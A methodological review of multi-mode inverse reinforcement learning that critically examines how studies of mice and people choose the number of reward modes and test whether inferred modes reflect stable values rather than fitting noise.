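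We can work out how much the modes could add at most. The paper does not give a formula for the test score, so assume that it weights each mode's action probability by the network's output h. No weight exceeds 1, so

Σ h(t,k) πₖ(a | s) ≤ Σ πₖ(a | s) = K × (the average of the K policies)

The average of the K policies is a single policy, so K modes can beat the best single policy by at most log K. It would be very hard to get close to this limit with a network that isn't given the action, because the modes could almost never share an action in the same state and the network would have to predict the active mode correctly at nearly every step.

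The robot gains are close to log K at every K, as we would expect if the network used the modes to encode the action. (The small excess over this limit at K = 2 is possible because the fitted single policy need not be the best one for held-out data.) The maze gains are far below the limit, but the two penalties on changes in the network's output make such encoding harder there. Sheng and colleagues set both penalties to zero for the robot.

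The pattern does not prove that the network copies the action. Reaching and grasping involve different movements, and the version of PRISM with explicit transition probabilities, which depend only on earlier observations, scored about as well, though Sheng and colleagues give no figures for it. A direct test would give the network only past actions and the current state, check that the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, and recompute the table. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* takes its test score from the forward pass, which satisfies this condition, and its best model's score levels off after four modes on recordings from the same maze.

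### Reporting a range

Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal criterion could reliably give a sensible number of states. They recommend combining the criteria with knowledge of the animal and checks of the model, and reporting several models when none is clearly better. A version of their procedure for multiple-intention IRL could look like this:

1. Set the range of K before fitting, using what is already known about the demonstrator and the task. Pohle and colleagues rarely find more than four states useful for animal movement. Calculate how long and how often a mode would have to occur for this data set to reveal it.
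2. Fit every K in the range from many random starting points. Choose among the starting points by their fit to the training data, so that the held-out data remain a fair test.
3. For each K, report the BIC, the held-out score per decision and how much that score varies between different held-out parts. Also report how long each mode lasts on average and what share of the decisions it covers.
4. Repeat the analysis with a quarter and then half of the trajectories. If the preferred K keeps rising with the amount of data, describe it as the level of detail that the data allow, not as the number of values the demonstrator has.
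5. For each additional mode, identify which earlier mode it splits and which decisions it explains better. Then add the most plausible missing feature to the model, such as the time since the last drink or the identity of the animal, and see whether the data still favour the extra mode.
6. Report every K that remains plausible, and say which findings hold for all of them.

The last step can make the choice of K less important. Going from three modes to four in the maze mainly split SWIRL's exploring mode into two with similar reward maps. A conclusion about how the mice seek water could therefore hold for both models, but a claim about how many ways they explore would depend on K.

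## How can a stable situational value be told from fitted noise?

A mode that appears at every plausible K could still come from chance patterns in the data or from something the model leaves out. A situational value should also reappear when its situation recurs and predict new behaviour there. The table lists tests of these and some weaker requirements, and shows which tests the papers on HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM report.

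| Test | HIQL | SWIRL | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering known rewards in simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fitting several modes to data from one noisy reward | No | No | No |
| Comparing rewards between random starts | No | In simulation only | No |
| Comparing rewards between halves of the data | No | No | No |
| Checking that a mode returns with its situation | In a two-spout task | Only visits to water and home | Only visits to water and home |
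| Predicting behaviour in a changed environment | No | No | No |
| Changing the context by experiment | Between groups of mice | No | No |
| Comparing modes with an independent measurement | No | With dopamine | No |

### Recovering known rewards

In a simulation, the researcher writes the reward functions, generates behaviour from them and compares the fitted rewards with the originals. All three papers do this on a grid of 25 squares with two modes. In all three, models that predicted behaviour well did not always recover the correct rewards.

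Zhu and colleagues measure reward errors by their effect on behaviour. They take the Boltzmann policy that follows from the inferred reward function, compute how much true reward it would collect starting from each square, and compare this with the demonstrator's own policy. HIQL predicted better than DIRL, but its value error was 5.58 for the mode in which the demonstrator heads for the goal, compared with 2.97 for DIRL at its best setting. HIQL had the lower value error for the mode in which the demonstrator gives up and returns to the start.

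Sheng and colleagues ran a similar test on their frustrated walker, using a slightly different error formula. PRISM had the best prediction score. These are the value errors, where lower is better:

| Model | Number of rewards | Heading for the goal | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| PRISM's reward-fitting method alone | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 1 | 5.32 | 6.67 |

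According to the paper's text, PRISM had the lowest error in both modes, but the single-reward model's error was 0.34 lower in the goal mode. That gap is within PRISM's stated uncertainty of 0.37, so the two performed about equally there. In the other mode, the second reward function lowered the error by only 17 per cent.

A model can predict better and still have worse rewards because the prediction score weights each square by how often the demonstrator visits it, and also depends on how well the model times the switches. The value error depends on rarely visited squares too, where HIQL and PRISM have few recorded choices to learn from.

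*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* gives the clearest case. Its simulated agent alternated between seeking home and seeking water, and the water mode rewarded arriving at the water and then leaving it. All four two-mode models predicted held-out behaviour better than a single reward function. Only the full model, with a memory of two positions and switching that depends on location, recovered the rewards accurately. A version without the memory still identified the active mode reliably in held-out data, so a researcher using it would have found the right number of modes and their timing but inferred the wrong rewards.

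That paper measures accuracy by the correlation between true and recovered reward maps. This can be too strict, because shaping can lower the correlation without changing the behaviour. The value error is unaffected by shaping but can be too lenient, because it misses any difference that would matter only in a new environment. Recomputing the value error after adding a wall to the grid would avoid both problems.

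Success in simulation also depends on how closely the simulated agent matches the model. SWIRL's agent had the kind of memory and switching that the full model assumes. Wang and colleagues recovered the rewards for nine simulated tasks with a correlation of 0.96, but their method was given the task label for each trajectory, so it did not have to find the modes.

The SWIRL paper also tests the effect of noise by scrambling a share of the states and actions in the training data. The full model stayed accurate with up to 10 per cent scrambled, remained usable up to 30 per cent and deteriorated beyond that. Moderate noise therefore does not hide two real modes. The test cannot show whether noise creates false modes, because the agent always had two.

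### Data from one noisy reward

A researcher could test whether noise creates modes by fitting one reward function to the real recordings, using it to simulate 100 data sets of the same size, and fitting the multi-mode model to each. Any extra modes in the simulated data are false, because a single reward function generated those data. To pass, the modes found in the real recordings should improve held-out prediction clearly more than the false ones, and last longer. One reward function can assign value to both the water port and home, so the false modes might well look like "water" and "home". The test would also show whether PRISM's network copies the current action.

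Studies in related fields have come close to this test. Pohle and colleagues simulated two-state animals. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* simulates choices from four-state models fitted to individual mice, keeping the real stimuli and session lengths, to check whether its method recovers the right model. The missing test would use the same procedure with a one-state model.

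*Rapid dynamics of electrophysiological connectome states are heritable*, a study of brain activity, refits its hidden Markov models to 50 artificial series in which the order of the states is disrupted. Shuffling would be too easy a test for IRL. Even a mouse with one reward function moves in an orderly way, because each position limits the next, and shuffling destroys that order along with any modes. Simulating data from a single fitted reward function preserves that order.

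Passing this test would rule out only the kind of noise that the researcher simulated. One reward function with a changing planning horizon could still explain the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Everyone in a task shares one reward function, and the model sums the reward over a number of steps that varies with the state. It correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of held-out actions at the crossing and 71.8 per cent on the highway, compared with 61.0 and 65.4 per cent when the horizon was fixed. A multi-mode model with a fixed horizon might have attributed that improvement to changing values. A harder version of the test would therefore simulate one reward function with a varying horizon or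 a varying β.

### Fitting the model twice

A mode that EM finds from only one starting point may be an artifact of that start. Zhu and colleagues do not report whether their ten starts for HIQL gave similar rewards.

Kim and colleagues compared their single reward function across separate training runs on the same data. The correlation between runs was about 0.80 at the crossing and 0.87 on the highway. These rewards come from neural networks, so the figures may not apply to HIQL's tables. Still, they suggest that two modes whose reward maps correlate at 0.8 may differ no more than two runs of the same mode.

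Quantities derived from a fitted model can be even less stable. Kim and colleagues also measured how much each person's planning horizon changes near another car. On the highway, its values barely agreed between runs (0.17 to 0.28), although they had chosen the length of one training stage partly to make this measure reproducible. Averaged over runs, the measure correlated at 0.42 with the drivers' self-reported impulsivity after they controlled for task score. That result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

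Agreement between starts shows only that the search is stable, because every start fits the same data, including its chance patterns. Fitting the model separately to two halves of the data is a better test and needs no new recordings. The researcher would pair the modes from the two halves and test whether modes from one half predict choices in the other. The paired modes should be compared by their log-odds between actions, which shaping does not affect. Three modes can be paired in six ways, and choosing the best pairing produces some agreement even between unrelated modes. The simulated data from one noisy reward would show how much agreement to expect.

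A researcher can split the data in half by day to test whether a mode lasts, or by mouse to test whether the mice share it. Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL to nine mice individually in another task, but they started every fit from the solution for all nine together so that the modes would line up. The similarity they found between the mice may partly reflect that shared starting point.

### When the situation returns

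In that task, thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly about three times in four, the water moved to the other spout. HIQL found an "exploration" mode, in which the mouse switches spouts whether or not it got water on the last try, and an "exploitation" mode, in which it stays after getting water and switches after getting none. On average, exploration became more likely just after the water moved, and exploitation became the more likely mode again as the mouse's choices improved.

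HIQL had no information about when the water moved, so the repeated return of the exploration mode is good evidence that the mode is more than noise. But the mode need not be a separate value, because the mouse could want water just as much throughout and change only its belief about where the water is.

SWIRL and PRISM provide weaker evidence of this kind. Their water modes tend to end with a visit to the water port, but a mode that didn't would be unlikely to be labelled "water". A convincing test needs a record of the situation that does not come from the behaviour, such as the driver's calendar.

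The usual held-out score does not provide this test, because a switching model can infer the mode from the choices just before. Predicting the first choice of the day from the calendar alone would be stricter. Suppose a model fitted to spring data finds the hurried mode on 85 per cent of meeting days and 20 per cent of free days. It should then predict these probabilities of overtaking the first lorry in autumn:

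Meeting days: 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.77

Free days: 0.20 × 0.88 + 0.80 × 0.12 = 0.27

If the driver overtakes the first lorry about half the time on both kinds of day, the modes do not depend on the kind of day, however well the model predicts whether the driver overtakes the tenth lorry from behaviour at the first nine.

### A changed environment

A reward function and a copied policy can make the same predictions until the environment changes. Suppose a thirsty mouse values water at 10 and can reach it in four steps through the left corridor or six through the right. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, it goes left 78 per cent of the time. The experimenter then adds a barrier that lengthens the left route to eight steps. The copied policy still predicts 78 per cent, but the reward function predicts 27 per cent. The mouse must have had time to discover the barrier, because otherwise the test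 measures its beliefs. It must also still be thirsty, because otherwise the mode may have changed.

Without such a change, prediction cannot show that a model needs a reward function. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a network that copied people's choices predicted 68.9 per cent of held-out actions at the crossing and 79.4 per cent on the highway, more than any model that inferred a reward. The held-out episodes used new maps and traffic but kept the same task rules.

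Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, fitted switching objectives to mice hunting crickets and had the model generate long stretches of behaviour, which reproduced key features of the animals' performance. This is a harder test of the policy than predicting the next action, because errors can build up over a long stretch, but any accurate copy of the policy would also pass it.

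Sheng and colleagues describe reward functions as transferable but do not test whether PRISM's rewards transfer to a changed environment. The best evidence for transfer comes from methods that do not have to find hidden modes within a trajectory. In the simulated maze with a moved barrier, the method of Yu and colleagues did far better than copying. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool data from agents with different rewards in the same environment. They assume the rewards are combinations of a few shared components, so one agent's data can help estimate another's reward in places the other never visited. In their experiments, the recovered rewards lost less value in new environments than those of competing methods.

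A failed transfer test is harder to interpret. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that some methods choose arbitrarily among the reward functions that fit the old behaviour, then use the chosen function's policy in the new environment. A poor prediction may then result from that arbitrary choice. The paper proposes using an average of the candidate functions instead.

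A better test of a mode would be whether any single reward function fits the behaviour in both environments. The equations of Cao and colleagues make this test possible. For a maze with 127 positions and four actions, two environments give 508 equations in 254 unknowns, so most pairs of policies share no reward function. If the mouse's two policies do share one, within sampling error, that is real evidence for a stable value.

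The choice of environments also matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collected demonstrations in every available environment, then chose the environments that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. This greatly reduced the number of demonstrations they needed. An experimenter could use a similar rule to decide which corridor to block.

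### Changing the context

In ordinary records, something else may cause both the context and the behaviour. A driver might book early meetings on days when they feel energetic, and drive faster on those days for the same reason. Setting the context by experiment removes this explanation.

Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL separately to two groups of ten mice in the same maze, one short of water and one not. The thirsty group had a mode that led straight to the water, and the other group had an exploring mode in its place. Both groups had a mode that led back to the entrance, which the paper calls "tired". It is an open question whether the two "tired" modes share the same reward function, which they could test by using one group's mode to predict the other group's return trips. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* cites a similar comparison in roundworms,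 *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, which found different strategies in fed and unfed worms.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, randomly varied the context for 300 people playing a timed game. The participants cooked onion soup and could give onions to a partner whose own supply was farther away. In the second round they took the partner's place, and a random half received onions from a computer player. In the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as in the first, while the others' sharing hardly changed.

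This design is right for testing a context-dependent reward, but the paper uses it only to analyse behaviour. It fits reward functions to two cultural groups, White and Latino participants, and reports that agents using those functions kept each group's level of altruism in varied kitchens and a new task. Fitting the helped and unhelped players separately would show whether receiving help changed the inferred reward for sharing. Even if it did, the players might have learned that sharing was expected of them, without caring more about their partner.

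### Measurements from outside the model

A measurement can support a mode if it played no part in the fitting. Wang and colleagues' maze analysis does not meet this condition. They compared their rewards with those inferred by an earlier model, which they treat as "effective ground truth", using the same trajectories divided into modes by an existing algorithm. Both sets of rewards correlated at about 0.4 with an idealized map that rewards only water in one mode, only home in another and every place equally in the third. Two models can agree this well because they share data and assumptions.

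Some studies fit hidden Markov models to choices, without inferring rewards, and relate the resulting states to measurements of the body and brain. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* relates animals' good and poor performance states to their arousal and to movements the task does not require. *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* finds long runs of trials in which monkeys are more or less willing to pursue rewards, regardless of the reward offered, and traces the changes to a region of the brainstem. The SWIRL paper, which does infer rewards, compares them with dopamine levels.

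The measurement also has to distinguish between the competing explanations. Low arousal could accompany either a loss of interest in water or careless choices, which a model might fit with a lower β. A more direct measurement for a "thirsty" mode would be to interrupt the session during different inferred modes, offer the mouse free water and record how much it drinks. A thirsty mouse should drink more even if it is choosing its route carelessly.

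## What do different models find in the same mice?

*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment that used the maze with 127 positions. Five later papers present models fitted to the recordings. All five report modes or maps with names like "water", "home" and "explore", but they differ on how many there are and which mice have them.

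### Seven hours in the dark

The maze is a tree of tunnels that fork at six levels, giving 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. A short tunnel connects the entrance to a cage with food and bedding, and each mouse could come and go freely for seven hours while an infrared camera filmed it in the dark. Ten mice had gone without water for up to 24 hours and could drink only from a port at one of the dead ends. Ten others had water in the cage and got none in the maze. Rosenberg and colleagues excluded one of these sated mice because it barely entered the maze.

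All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. The direct route requires six correct choices in a row, each among three options. Late in the night, the mice made all six correctly on about three quarters of their runs from the entrance to the port.

Rosenberg and colleagues then sorted the behaviour by simple rules, without inferring rewards. They counted a direct walk to the port as one state, a direct walk to the exit as another, and everything else as exploring. By this definition, the thirsty mice explored for 84 per cent of their time in the maze and the sated mice for 95 per cent.

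### Two modes or three?

The table compares these rules with the fitted models.

| Method | Data | K | How K was chosen | Modes or maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Thirsty mice, all time in the maze | 3 | By definition | Water, exit, explore |
| DIRL | Thirsty mice, 200 short, similar trips | 2 | Held-out score levelled off | Water, home |
| DIRL | Sated mice, 207 short, similar trips | 2 | Best held-out score | Explore, home |
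| HIQL | The same 200 trips | 2 | Lowest BIC | Thirsty, tired |
| HIQL | The same 207 trips | 2 | Lowest BIC | Exploring, tired |
| SWIRL | Thirsty mice, 238 stretches of 500 steps | 3 | Held-out score and simplicity | Water, home, explore |
| PRISM | The same 238 stretches | 3 | Known goals, slowing gains, comparison with SWIRL | Water, home, explore |
| Behavioural motifs | Thirsty mice, segments sorted by SWIRL's method | 3 | Taken from SWIRL | Water, home, explore |

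The difference between two modes and three comes largely from the data preparation. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to find the similar trips that DIRL needs. The clustering also removed each mouse's first 25 or so trips, when it was still learning the maze. Each thirsty mouse made over a hundred trips, so the 200 selected trips are less than a fifth of the total. They contain about 4,000 one-second steps, or 3 per cent of the roughly 33 hours that the thirsty mice spent in the maze altogether.

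Two maps seem to be enough for these trips. When Ashwood and colleagues allowed a third, it repeated the water map, which adds nothing because only the sum of the two copies' weights affects the reward. HIQL reached the same number with a different model and criterion, but it used the same selected trips.

SWIRL and PRISM used long stretches of the record, including the wandering that the clustering left out, and found a third mode. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* reports that three modes fitted best, although the held-out score kept rising up to four modes. It kept three for simplicity, because the fourth mainly split "explore" into two similar maps.

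The later papers do not independently confirm this number. Sheng and colleagues chose three modes for PRISM partly to compare it directly with SWIRL, and Wang and colleagues took the modes for their motif model from SWIRL's segmentation method. PRISM's three modes match SWIRL's. Sheng and colleagues write that they also match DIRL's, but DIRL found no "explore" map in the thirsty mice.

The simplest model in the SWIRL paper has the same structure as HIQL, a plain Markov chain with no memory. On the long stretches, it produced "water" segments in which the mouse never visited the port, "home" segments that were hard to interpret, and many rapid switches. HIQL's two clean modes may therefore come largely from the selection of short, similar trips rather than from the model.

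The evidence for several modes can also disappear when a different network assigns them. With three modes and its usual recurrent network, PRISM had a held-out score of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, although part of this lead could come from letting the network see the current action. With a transformer instead, three modes scored −0.87 on the same data, the same as a single reward function.

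### Water and home

Every model fitted to the thirsty mice found one mode or map that leads to the port and another that leads to the entrance. These are easy to detect because the mice run straight to both places, but the agreement is still useful, since the models differ so much in how rewards can change.

Rosenberg and colleagues have independent evidence for both goals. They rotated the whole maze by 180 degrees for four experienced mice, so that any scent trail would lead to the wrong dead end. Three went to the real port first, and the fourth checked the wrong place once before going to the real port. So the mice were heading for a location they knew, not simply following a smell.

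The mice returned home just as directly. On their first trip deep into the maze, most of the 19 mice walked directly to the exit from a dead end, the farthest possible starting point. A mouse choosing at random at six three-way junctions would get all six right about once in 729 attempts. Both the thirsty and the sated mice did this, which makes "home" the best-supported goal in the data.

The reward for SWIRL's "home" mode peaks at the central junction, which mice pass on their way out and whenever they cross from one half of the maze to the other. Some "home" segments could therefore be crossings.

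The name "tired", which Zhu and colleagues gave to HIQL's homeward mode, has much weaker support. Ashwood and colleagues likewise explain the rising weight of DIRL's home map by satiation and fatigue. But in their fit, home becomes more rewarding than water after about six seconds, and it seems unlikely that a mouse tires so quickly and then keeps making trips all night. A simpler explanation is that the mouse has just emptied the water port.

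Two other observations by Rosenberg and colleagues are evidence against fatigue as the reason mice went home. The mice's rate of leaving the maze was essentially constant throughout a visit, whereas tiring mice should become more likely to leave the longer they stay. Mice were also most likely to go back into the maze immediately after returning to the cage, when tired mice should be resting, and this rate fell by a factor of four over the next minute. Each trip ends at the exit by definition, so a model fitted to whole trips will tend to put a homeward mode last, whatever the reason for leaving.

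### Three meanings of "explore"

Rosenberg and colleagues define exploring as everything except direct walks to the port and the exit. In SWIRL and PRISM, it is a mode with its own reward function, which spreads value over much of the maze. In the short trips of the sated mice, exploring seems to mean mainly leaving the entrance. DIRL's "explore" map scores home lowest and a place close to home very high, so a mouse that follows it walks into the maze.

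HIQL's "exploring" mode in the sated mice is also brief. Zhu and colleagues report that it is more likely to switch to "tired" at the next step than to continue. In a Markov chain, such a mode lasts less than two steps on average, which is under two seconds here. By the simple rules, however, the same mice spent 95 per cent of their time in the maze exploring, so the two uses of the word cannot refer to the same behaviour.

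The evidence for the second DIRL map in these mice is also unsettled. Ashwood and colleagues found that two maps predicted held-out trips best. When Zhu and colleagues reran DIRL on the same trips with the original code and settings, adding maps brought no improvement.

Even in the long stretches, "explore" may not be something the mice value. Rosenberg and colleagues found that exploring mice follow a few turning habits. They tend to go forward rather than turn back, to alternate left and right turns, and to take a side branch rather than go straight. A simulated walker with only these habits, and no goal or map of the maze, searched about 87 per cent as efficiently as the mice.

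A reward model can imitate turning habits. With a memory of two positions, SWIRL can represent a dislike of turning back as a low reward for returning to the previous position. It predicted the mice's behavior better with a memory of three or four positions than with two. The paper suggests this is because a mouse may not know the whole maze and so has to rely on where it has been, but turning habits could produce the same improvement.

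SWIRL's "explore" mode also partly reflects the port's timing. On a scale from 0 to 1, it assigns a reward of 1.0 to leaving the port, 0.4 to staying there and 0.7 to arriving from elsewhere. Some of the apparent curiosity about the rest of the maze could therefore be mice leaving a port that has just stopped giving water.

A mode like PRISM's "explore", in which the mouse has no dominant target and chooses less decisively, could also come from a lower β. The "water" and "home" modes each predict a specific destination, so they are easier to distinguish from noise.

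### Mice that had no reason to visit the port

The models should not find the "water" mode in the sated mice, and neither DIRL nor HIQL does. DIRL gives the port almost exactly the same reward as the average of the other positions, and neither of HIQL's two modes leads to the port.

This is good evidence that the models do not infer a water goal just because the maze has a water port. It does not show that thirst changes the reward, because the port gave water to the thirsty mice but not to the sated ones. Testing sated mice with a working port would separate the effect of thirst from the effect of the port. If those mice learned where the water was but rarely went there, the difference between the thirsty and sated mice would lie in what they wanted.

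DIRL and HIQL found "explore" only in the sated mice, although the thirsty mice explored in the same way and for most of their time. Rosenberg and colleagues counted how many dead-end visits a mouse needed to see half of the dead ends. A perfect searcher needs 32 and a random walker about 139. Both groups of mice needed about 83, and their turning habits were nearly identical. The mode is probably missing from the thirsty mice's results because the clustering removed the trips that contained it.

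The SWIRL and PRISM papers report fits only to the thirsty mice, so their "explore" mode has not been tested on the sated ones. A simple test would be to use the mode fitted to the thirsty mice to predict the sated mice's moves. Rosenberg and colleagues' results suggest that it would predict them well, except near the port. If it did, the mode would be a way of moving through the maze that both groups share, whether or not it should be called a value.

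The motif model helps little with this question. Wang and colleagues found that most of its motifs contribute mainly to one of the three modes, and they interpret this as competition between motivations. But SWIRL's method had already sorted the trajectories by where the mice were heading, so movements towards the port would end up mostly in the "water" group whether or not motivations compete.

### Exploring or disengaged?

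In the task where the water moved between two spouts, Zhu and colleagues had 64 sessions from nine mice, with about 87 choices per session. HIQL's state was the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes, because the model predicted held-out choices less well with longer histories.

BIC allowed either two or three modes, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically. The third mode, besides "exploitation" and "exploration", is "disengaged".

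| Mode | After getting water | After getting none | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Usually stays | Usually switches | 86% |
| Disengaged | Usually stays | Chooses at random | 64% |
| Exploration | Usually switches | Usually switches | 56% |
| All choices together | | | 74% |

The differences in accuracy follow largely from how the modes are defined, so they do not confirm that the modes are real. A mouse that switches after every choice will be right half the time, which is close to the 56 per cent for "exploration". A mouse that always stays after getting water and switches after getting none makes a mistake only when the water moves. HIQL assigns choices to the mode whose policy they fit, so "exploitation" was bound to include more of the correct ones.

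Better evidence is that "exploration" was more likely just after the water moved if "exploitation" had been more likely just before, which the two policies do not require. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an engaged mouse explores deliberately, while a disengaged one chooses at random. But a model with two modes allows only one alternative to exploitation, so this contrast depends on the number of modes, K, which the data did not settle.

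There is also little data for each mouse. A history of three choices, each with two options and two outcomes, can take 64 forms, which makes 192 combinations of history and mode. Each mouse made about 620 choices, or about three per combination on average, so a difference between two mice in one of these reward functions could easily be due to chance.

### Rewards in an empty arena

The SWIRL paper also analyses mice that wandered around an empty arena. Earlier software had divided their movements into short recurring units called syllables, such as grooming, sniffing or pausing. SWIRL treated the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action. The data contained 159 trajectories of 300 syllables each, limited to the nine most common types. The paper uses five modes because the held-out score levelled off at that number.

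Two of the modes strongly favour pausing, and both became more common later in the recordings. This fits earlier findings that the mice slow down and disengage over time. A label like "tired" would be better supported here than in the maze, although the mice could equally have become bored or used to the arena.

All four versions of SWIRL predicted held-out syllables better than two hidden Markov models that copy behaviour without inferring rewards. The paper goes too far in concluding from this that learning rewards helps to explain the behaviour. Cao and colleagues' result implies that a reward for every pair of syllables can reproduce any policy that gives each action some probability, so the simplest SWIRL model can produce the same behaviour as the basic copying model. The paper notes how closely the two correspond. SWIRL's better score probably comes from how the models were fitted.

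The single-reward model's score also suggests that this baseline was fitted badly. It was −2.206, which, if the units are nats per syllable, is no better than guessing at random among nine syllables (−2.197). Since the researchers had merged repeated syllables, guessing among the eight syllables other than the current one would score −2.08. With nearly 48,000 syllables of data, a table of how often each syllable follows each of the others should do at least that well, and a single reward function could reproduce that table.

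The recordings also included dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions. For each mode, the paper reports the correlation between the reward map and average dopamine fluctuations while that mode was active. The five correlations were 0.04, 0.18, 0.27, 0.40 and 0.48. The highest was for a mode that favours sniffing, where the reward map accounts for only about 23 per cent of the variation in dopamine. The lowest was for a mode that discourages pausing and grooming.

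The fitting used no dopamine data, but reward shaping changes the correlations with dopamine. Each action here is the next syllable, so shaping adds a constant to each row of the reward map and subtracts a related constant from each column. Different constants could raise the 0.04 correlation or lower the 0.48 one, so these figures do not show that dopamine tracks reward better in one mode than in another.

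A fairer test would compare dopamine with a quantity that reward shaping does not change, such as the log-odds between two possible next syllables. It should also check whether the reward map predicts dopamine better than transition frequency does. If it does not, the correlations may show only that dopamine is higher during common movements.

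## What has been found in people?

Unlike mice, people can say what they want, but most researchers who fit several reward functions to human behaviour still rely on the behaviour alone. Some study decisions people make in a game, a car or a classroom. Others study people's choices between pairs of answers, which developers use to train language models.

### Sharing money in a group

*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) fitted HIQL to the choices of people playing a public goods game. In each round, every player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Suppose each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of four players. Contributing a token then earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so a player who cares only about money keeps everything. Average contributions usually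 start well above zero and then fall. Economists disagree about how much of this comes from caring about others and how much from confusion about the game.

The data combine published experiments and cover 2,938 players and 50,390 decisions. The games lasted 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds, and players saw the others' average contribution after each round.

Hausladen and colleagues first grouped the players by the shape of their contributions over time. They used dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two sequences to find the best match, so a player who stops contributing in round 3 can still resemble one who stops in round 8. Their quality measures were highest at five groups, but they chose six to balance those measures against ease of interpretation. They then fitted HIQL to each group. The state was the others' average contribution and the action was the player's own, each divided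 into five levels.

The table shows the groups for the 362 players in ten-round games. Separation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that players are on average as close to another group as to their own.

| Group | Typical behaviour | Separation | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riders | Contribute almost nothing | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Switchers | Alternate between high and low contributions | 0.00 | −0.72 |
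| Threshold switchers | Contribute nearly everything, then suddenly almost nothing | 0.10 | −0.59 |
| Farsighted free riders | Start high and decline towards the end | 0.05 | −0.88 |
| Unconditional cooperators | Contribute a lot even when others don't | 0.29 | −0.67 |
| Consistent cooperators | Contribute a lot in groups that do the same | 0.48 | −0.33 |

Each of the six groups has two intentions, which the paper calls cooperative and defecting. The fits start from the same parameters, but each group gets its own pair of reward functions, twelve in all. The reward function for the cooperative intention may therefore differ between free riders and cooperators.

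Economists already knew most of these types. Hausladen and colleagues' new claim is that the Switchers, who make up 21.4 per cent of players, keep changing between two intentions rather than playing noisily or learning slowly. Earlier studies had left between 18.5 and 32 per cent of players in categories such as "confused" or "other".

I don't think the model supports this. The inferred chance that a Switcher changes intention is about 50 per cent per round. With two intentions, this is the same as choosing one at random before every decision, and as we saw earlier, no amount of data can then distinguish two modes from one. A single reward function that values giving everything and giving nothing about equally would produce the same behaviour. The held-out score also fits this explanation. If its units are nats per decision, predicting the highest and lowest contributions with equal probability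 would score −0.69 for a player who made only those two, and the Switchers' score is −0.72.

The threshold switchers are better evidence for a change of mode because they switch once and don't switch back. But they may have stopped trusting the other players without caring any less about them.

### Why two intentions?

Hausladen and colleagues chose two intentions by fitting the model to all the players together. The second intention raised the held-out score by 0.66, the third by 0.31, and the fourth and fifth by 0.19 each. A model with one intention has to average free riders and cooperators, so much of the gain from a second could come from separating these two groups, even if no player switches intentions. Comparing the model with a mixture model that gives each player one fixed intention would show how much switching adds.

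The paper also cites BIC, which rose by 75.2 when a second intention was added and by 88.7, 101.6 and 114.4 for the next three. Since a lower BIC is better, these figures favour a single intention. The paper's reason for preferring two is that the first rise was the smallest.

The rises look like an error, because BIC requires the log-likelihood of the whole data set and the figures match a calculation that uses the average. If the second intention adds 12 parameters and n is 588, a fifth of the players, the penalty is 12 × log 588 = 76.5, and subtracting twice the average gain of 0.66 leaves 75.2. With 14, 16 and 18 added parameters, the same formula gives the other three figures to within 0.1. Using the total would multiply each gain by at least 588, and BIC would then fall at every step up to five intentions, the most they tried, so neither calculation selects two intentions.

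Hausladen and colleagues did not compare HIQL with a fitted learning model, so we don't know whether switching intentions predict these players' choices better than learning does. They argue that learning models cannot explain sharp reversals because those models describe gradual adjustment. But a player who learns very fast and repeats whatever paid well in the last round can also reverse sharply.

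Switchers made up 41 per cent of players in 7-round games, 34 per cent in 10-round games, 10 per cent in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that players settle on a strategy as they gain experience. However, the 7-round games had groups of 10 to 100 people, while most of the longer games had groups of three to five. Some of the 20-round games also allowed players to punish each other.

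The definition of a Switcher may also make Switchers look more common in short games. It requires an autocorrelation below 0.15 between one round and the next, and the usual estimate of autocorrelation is too low in short sequences. If the true value is 0.3, the estimate averages roughly 0 over seven rounds and 0.23 over thirty, so the same player could count as a Switcher only in the short game. Applying the definition to just the first seven rounds of the 30-round games would show whether players really settle down.

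### Drivers and a dam

Snoswell and colleagues studied taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, where drivers often took very different routes between the same two places. They divided the streets into 292,604 segments and described each by its road type, number of lanes and part of the city. After a preliminary clustering of the trips suggested about three modes, they fitted the rewards to 1,000 trips at a time and tested them on 8,000 others.

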